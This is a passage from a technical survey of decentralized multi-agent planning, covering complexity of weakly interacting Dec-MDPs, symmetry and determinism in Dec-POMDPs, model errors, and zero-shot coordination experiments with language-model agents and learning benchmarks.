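Many real teams are almost independent, in that their members mostly work alone and only occasionally interfere with each other. However, several of the restricted Dec-MDPs that Allen proved NEXP-complete in 2009 relax independence only mildly.

One relaxation keeps the rewards independent but lets agents affect each other's local states. In road traffic, for example, the team's reward can be the sum of each driver's reward for a short trip, but cars slow one another down. Allen's proof starts from the tiling problem, in which the reward depends on both agents' tiles, and makes agent 2's choice of tile part of agent 1's local state. Agent 1's local reward can then depend on both tiles. A sum of local rewards can therefore replace a shared reward if one agent's actions can change another's local state.

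Event-driven models, which Becker and colleagues introduced in 2004, allow agents to interact only in specific ways. An event is any of a chosen set of moves by one agent, such as unlocking a gate. A dependency links the event to certain actions of another agent, and those actions have different chances of success once the event has happened. For example, a robot's attempt to drive through the gate might succeed with probability 0.9 if its partner has unlocked it and 0 otherwise. The agents are otherwise independent, and each knows its own local state.

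These problems are also NEXP-complete, because dependencies can carry messages. When the agents in the tiling proof repeat their digits, Allen uses dependencies to copy each digit into the other agent's local state. A board with more than a million squares needs only 40 dependencies for this, plus one for each type of tile.

In a third model, from Anyuan Guo and Victor Lesser, agents affect each other only by changing which actions are available. Suppose robot 2 parks in front of one of two doors. Robot 1 can use only the other door, and so learns one bit about robot 2. Guo had shown that such problems are at least NP-hard. Allen proved that they are NEXP-complete by using lists of available actions to force each agent to record its partner's digits.

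### What limited interaction still offers

Allen argues that event-driven problems are in NP if the number of dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. For each dependency, the proof adds one bit to the agents' local states to record whether the event has happened. With 1,024 states, ten dependencies give at most about a million combinations of states and bits, whereas 100 dependencies give about 10³³.

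However, a single bit doesn't record when the event happened. Suppose robot 1 finishes a job at either step 1 or step 2, and then needs a wrench in the first case and a saw in the second. Robot 2 checks on the job after each step and later brings one of the tools. By then the bit shows only that the job is done. If both finishing times are equally likely, a policy that uses only the bit brings the wrong tool half the time. If robot 2 remembers when the job was finished, it can always bring the right one.

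Letting the agents remember when things happened repairs the proof for any fixed number of dependencies. If the number of dependencies grows logarithmically, the number of cases to remember can grow faster than any polynomial, so the repaired proof no longer shows that the problem is in NP.

Becker and colleagues also found that their coverage-set algorithm works for event-driven problems when the total reward is a sum of local rewards. The algorithm's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of dependencies, so it suits teams that rarely interact.

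In 2010, Stefan Witwicki and Edmund Durfee introduced the transition-decoupled POMDP, in which agents affect each other through particular features of the world, each controlled by only one agent. For example, if robot 1 controls a gate, robot 2 needs to know only how likely the gate is to be open at each step, not how robot 1 spends the rest of its time. Many of robot 1's policies may produce the same probabilities, so the planner can search over these probabilities instead of whole policies. This helps most when the agents share few features. If robot 2 can learn about robot 1 from what it has already seen of the gate, the probabilities must also depend on that history.

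Other methods use local rewards without requiring independent transitions. In an example from Oliehoek and colleagues, two firefighters are near house 2, which is on fire. One can see whether house 1 is burning, and the other can see house 3. The reward is a sum over houses, as in an ND-POMDP, but each firefighter's actions affect the fires their teammates later face.

Oliehoek and colleagues treat each step as a Bayesian game, a one-step game in which each agent has private information, called its type, and follows a rule that assigns an action to every type it might have. If two neighboring agents have eight types and three actions each, there are 3¹⁶ possible pairs of rules, or about 43 million. But each agent has only one type at a time, so their expected reward is a sum over 64 pairs of types, each with nine possible joint actions. A planner can store one number for each combination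 of type pair and joint action, 576 in all, and use message passing to find a good combination of rules.

Finding the best combination still takes exponential time in the number of types. For problems with many steps, the method also approximates the agents' future rewards and the probabilities of their types, so it can't guarantee an optimal policy. It handled a firefighting problem with 1,000 agents, when no earlier Dec-POMDP method had handled more than 20.

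Allen also proposed a measure of difficulty for any Dec-POMDP, called the influence gap, which is how much the agents differ in their control over what happens to the team. In experiments on problems with a larger gap, optimal dynamic programming worked better, and approximate methods needed less computation to come close to their best results. This makes sense because a problem in which one agent controls almost everything is close to a single-agent problem.

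### Interchangeable agents

Symmetry can simplify planning even when agents interact strongly. The policy-counting method that Karabulut and Braun published in August 2026 can also handle teams with several groups of interchangeable agents. It requires agents in the same group to have the same possible actions and observations. The transition, reward and observation functions must stay the same if any two agents in a group swap actions or observations.

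Suppose 12 interchangeable agents each choose action a or b. There are 495 ways for eight of them to choose a and four to choose b, but all have the same effect, so the planner needs only one entry for the counts (8, 4). The same idea applies to policies. With two possible observations, each agent has eight two-step trees, and the planner records how many agents follow each:

| Steps | Trees per agent | Joint policies for 12 agents | Different counts |
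|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4,096 | 13 |
| 2 | 8 | about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 50,388 |
| 3 | 128 | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ | about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ |

Karabulut and Braun prove that the running time of their dynamic programming method, like the number of counts, is polynomial in the size of the team if the number of groups, the horizon and the numbers of actions and observations are fixed. An earlier method from 2022 also counted actions and observations but built the counts into the policies, so the number of policies still grew exponentially with the size of the team.

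The polynomial's degree can be very high. For a single group, it is one less than the number of trees, so in this example it is 7 for two steps, 127 for three and 32,767 for four. Karabulut and Braun conclude that counting is worthwhile only for large teams, with at least about ten times as many agents as actions and observations.

The symmetry condition also requires more than identical robots. If the state records that robot 1 is in the kitchen and robot 2 is in the hall, swapping their actions changes what happens, so the robots aren't interchangeable. The condition fits Dec-Tiger, where the agents have no positions, and it could fit a swarm whose state records only totals, such as the amount of a drug released so far.

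### Surroundings without chance events

You et al. study deterministic Dec-POMDPs, in which chance affects only the initial state. After that, each state and joint action lead to exactly one next state and one joint observation. For example, a robot may not know which roads are blocked, but it always sees whether a road is open when it gets there.

Determinism makes a best response easier to find because the agent's uncertainty can only shrink. Each observation rules out some initial states, and no later chance event adds any uncertainty. The planner by You and colleagues first finds a policy for each agent by assuming that its teammates see the state. It then improves one agent's policy at a time, as JESP does.

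They tested it on two problems, both with two agents. In the Canadian traveler problem, the agents cross a grid in which some roads may be blocked. In the collecting problem, they deliver boxes without initially knowing where the boxes are, or where they themselves are. The table compares their planner with MCJESP, an earlier method that also looks for an equilibrium:

| Problem | States | Value, new planner | Seconds | Value, MCJESP | Seconds |
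|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler, 5 uncertain roads | 2,600 | 912.7 | 2 | 874.4 | 159 |
| Traveler, 8 uncertain roads | 65,500 | 867.6 | 15 | 743.8 | 198 |
| Traveler, 12 uncertain roads | 1.05 million | 798.5 | 571 | 459.6 | 1,381 |
| Traveler, 14 uncertain roads | over 10 million | 873.2 | 1,707 | 531.1 | 4,116 |
| Collecting, 2 boxes | 4,700 | 184.4 | 2 | 177.5 | 384 |
| Collecting, 3 boxes | 52,900 | 267.7 | 45 | 253.0 | 629 |
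| Collecting, 4 boxes | 2.82 million | 315.6 | 4,662 | 237.1 | 8,510 |

A third planner, InfJESP, found slightly better policies for the smallest version of each problem but couldn't solve the larger ones. Multi-agent A∗, which searches for an optimal policy, ran out of memory on the smallest traveler problem with a horizon of ten steps.

Determinism also lowers the worst-case complexity of Dec-POMDPs from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, provided the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the input. This follows from the definitions, although You and colleagues don't give the argument. Under a fixed deterministic joint policy, each initial state leads to only one sequence of actions and observations, so a planner can describe everything the team will do by listing one sequence for each initial state. With such a horizon, the list is short enough to check in polynomial time, so the problem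 is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because the earlier map-coloring problem involves no chance after the environment has drawn the two countries.

Real sensors are rarely perfect. If a planner treats them as perfect and a camera misreads an open road as blocked, the agent permanently rules out the true state. With an error rate of 1%, the probability of at least one misreading in 100 observations is about 63%.

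### Planning with the wrong model

All these planners assume that the tables of probabilities and rewards are correct. Suppose a planner believes that each Dec-Tiger agent hears the correct side with probability 0.85, and chooses the optimal three-step policy for that accuracy. Each agent listens twice and opens a door only if its two sounds agree. The policy's true value depends on the agents' actual accuracy:

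| Actual accuracy | Value of the policy | Value of always listening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.19 | −6 |
| 0.80 | −0.11 | −6 |
| 0.70 | −12.71 | −6 |

At an accuracy of 0.70, the team would do better if it never opened a door. Poor hearing harms the team because it makes each agent more likely to open the tiger's door and makes the agents more likely to open different doors.

A team can correct its model by learning from experience. But if the agents learn separately, each may learn a policy that works only with its training partner.

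### Agents that have not agreed on their policies

Oliehoek and colleagues consider it reasonable to compute a joint policy centrally in advance when someone designs the team as a whole. This doesn't work for cars from different manufacturers that meet on a narrow road, or for software agents from different companies that work on the same code.

Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. They measure it by comparing self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself or the partner it trained with, with cross-play, in which independently developed agents play together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) reports on language models playing nine small cooperative games.

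In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or she can take a penalty of 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

If the players have agreed on what the light means, they always earn 10. A planner could choose either of two equally good conventions. But if the players haven't agreed, Bob's guess is right only half the time and his expected reward is 0. Alice should then remove the wall, for a total of 5, so agreeing beforehand earns the team 5 more.

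Cross-play scores were well below 5, even though the prompts explained that the models would play with independently developed partners. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, which worked when it played with itself, but GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. In their written reasoning, both described their own convention as the usual or natural one.

Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model that always found the same convention natural could then have earned 10, but coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

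Models that wrote their policies as code often listed the animals alphabetically and matched "cat" with whichever lamp setting they put first. This resembles Boutilier's suggestion that agents agree on an order for their actions, except that the models hadn't agreed on one. Some put "on" before "off", so a lit lamp meant a cat, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a lit lamp meant a dog. Translating the game into German reverses the order of the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

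Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Most models in the main tests were about a year old at the time of the study, and results for newer ones were mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe policy without special instructions.

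Hayler and colleagues helped the models by giving them a shared rule, which was to avoid any convention that they could replace with an equally good one. In the cat and dog game, the models then consistently removed the wall and earned 5. The rule reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also discouraged models from developing a convention while playing, even in games that gave them time to do so. The rule had less effect on models that wrote code.

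Agents that avoid arbitrary conventions can still fail to coordinate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. A training method called other-play relabels the colors and positions at random, so agents can't learn a rule such as "always pick green". But it gives them no other way to choose, and two random picks match only 20% of the time.

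Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's neural network is focusing on, and train the agents to focus on the same objects. This gave the best cross-play results in all three of their test problems. However, the agents receive information that agents in a basic Dec-POMDP don't have, so some of the improvement may come from the extra communication channel.

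### Do learning benchmarks require decentralized reasoning?

Researchers often describe multi-agent learning benchmarks as Dec-POMDPs even when the agents see everything. Benintendi and colleagues model all their experiments as Dec-POMDPs, but in their version of Level-Based Foraging, both agents see the whole 12 × 12 grid. The agents must choose the same one of eight apples to collect together, but they have no hidden state to infer, so the problem is an MMDP by the definitions used here.

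The label is still formally correct, because every MMDP is also a Dec-POMDP. But an algorithm's success on such a benchmark is weak evidence that it can handle separate observations. Overcooked, a cooking game widely used to test coordination, had a similar limitation. OvercookedV2 therefore hides some information and gives the players different views. In one layout, only one player sees the recipe, and the other has to infer the dish from the ingredients the first player carries.

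The experiments by Tessera and colleagues support the same conclusion, since memory gave a reliable advantage in fewer than half of their 37 scenarios. Whether memory helps is only a partial test, though, because agents may need it to track a hidden state even when they share all their observations, and agents without memory may still have to coordinate using different observations.

For small benchmarks, researchers can also compare the team's optimal values with separate observations, shared observations and a visible state. In Dec-Tiger the three values are far apart, so both the hidden state and the separation of the agents matter. A small gap is harder to interpret. In the parcel example, sharing observations adds little to the team's value, but only because agents that don't share them can agree on what a mark on the blackboard means.
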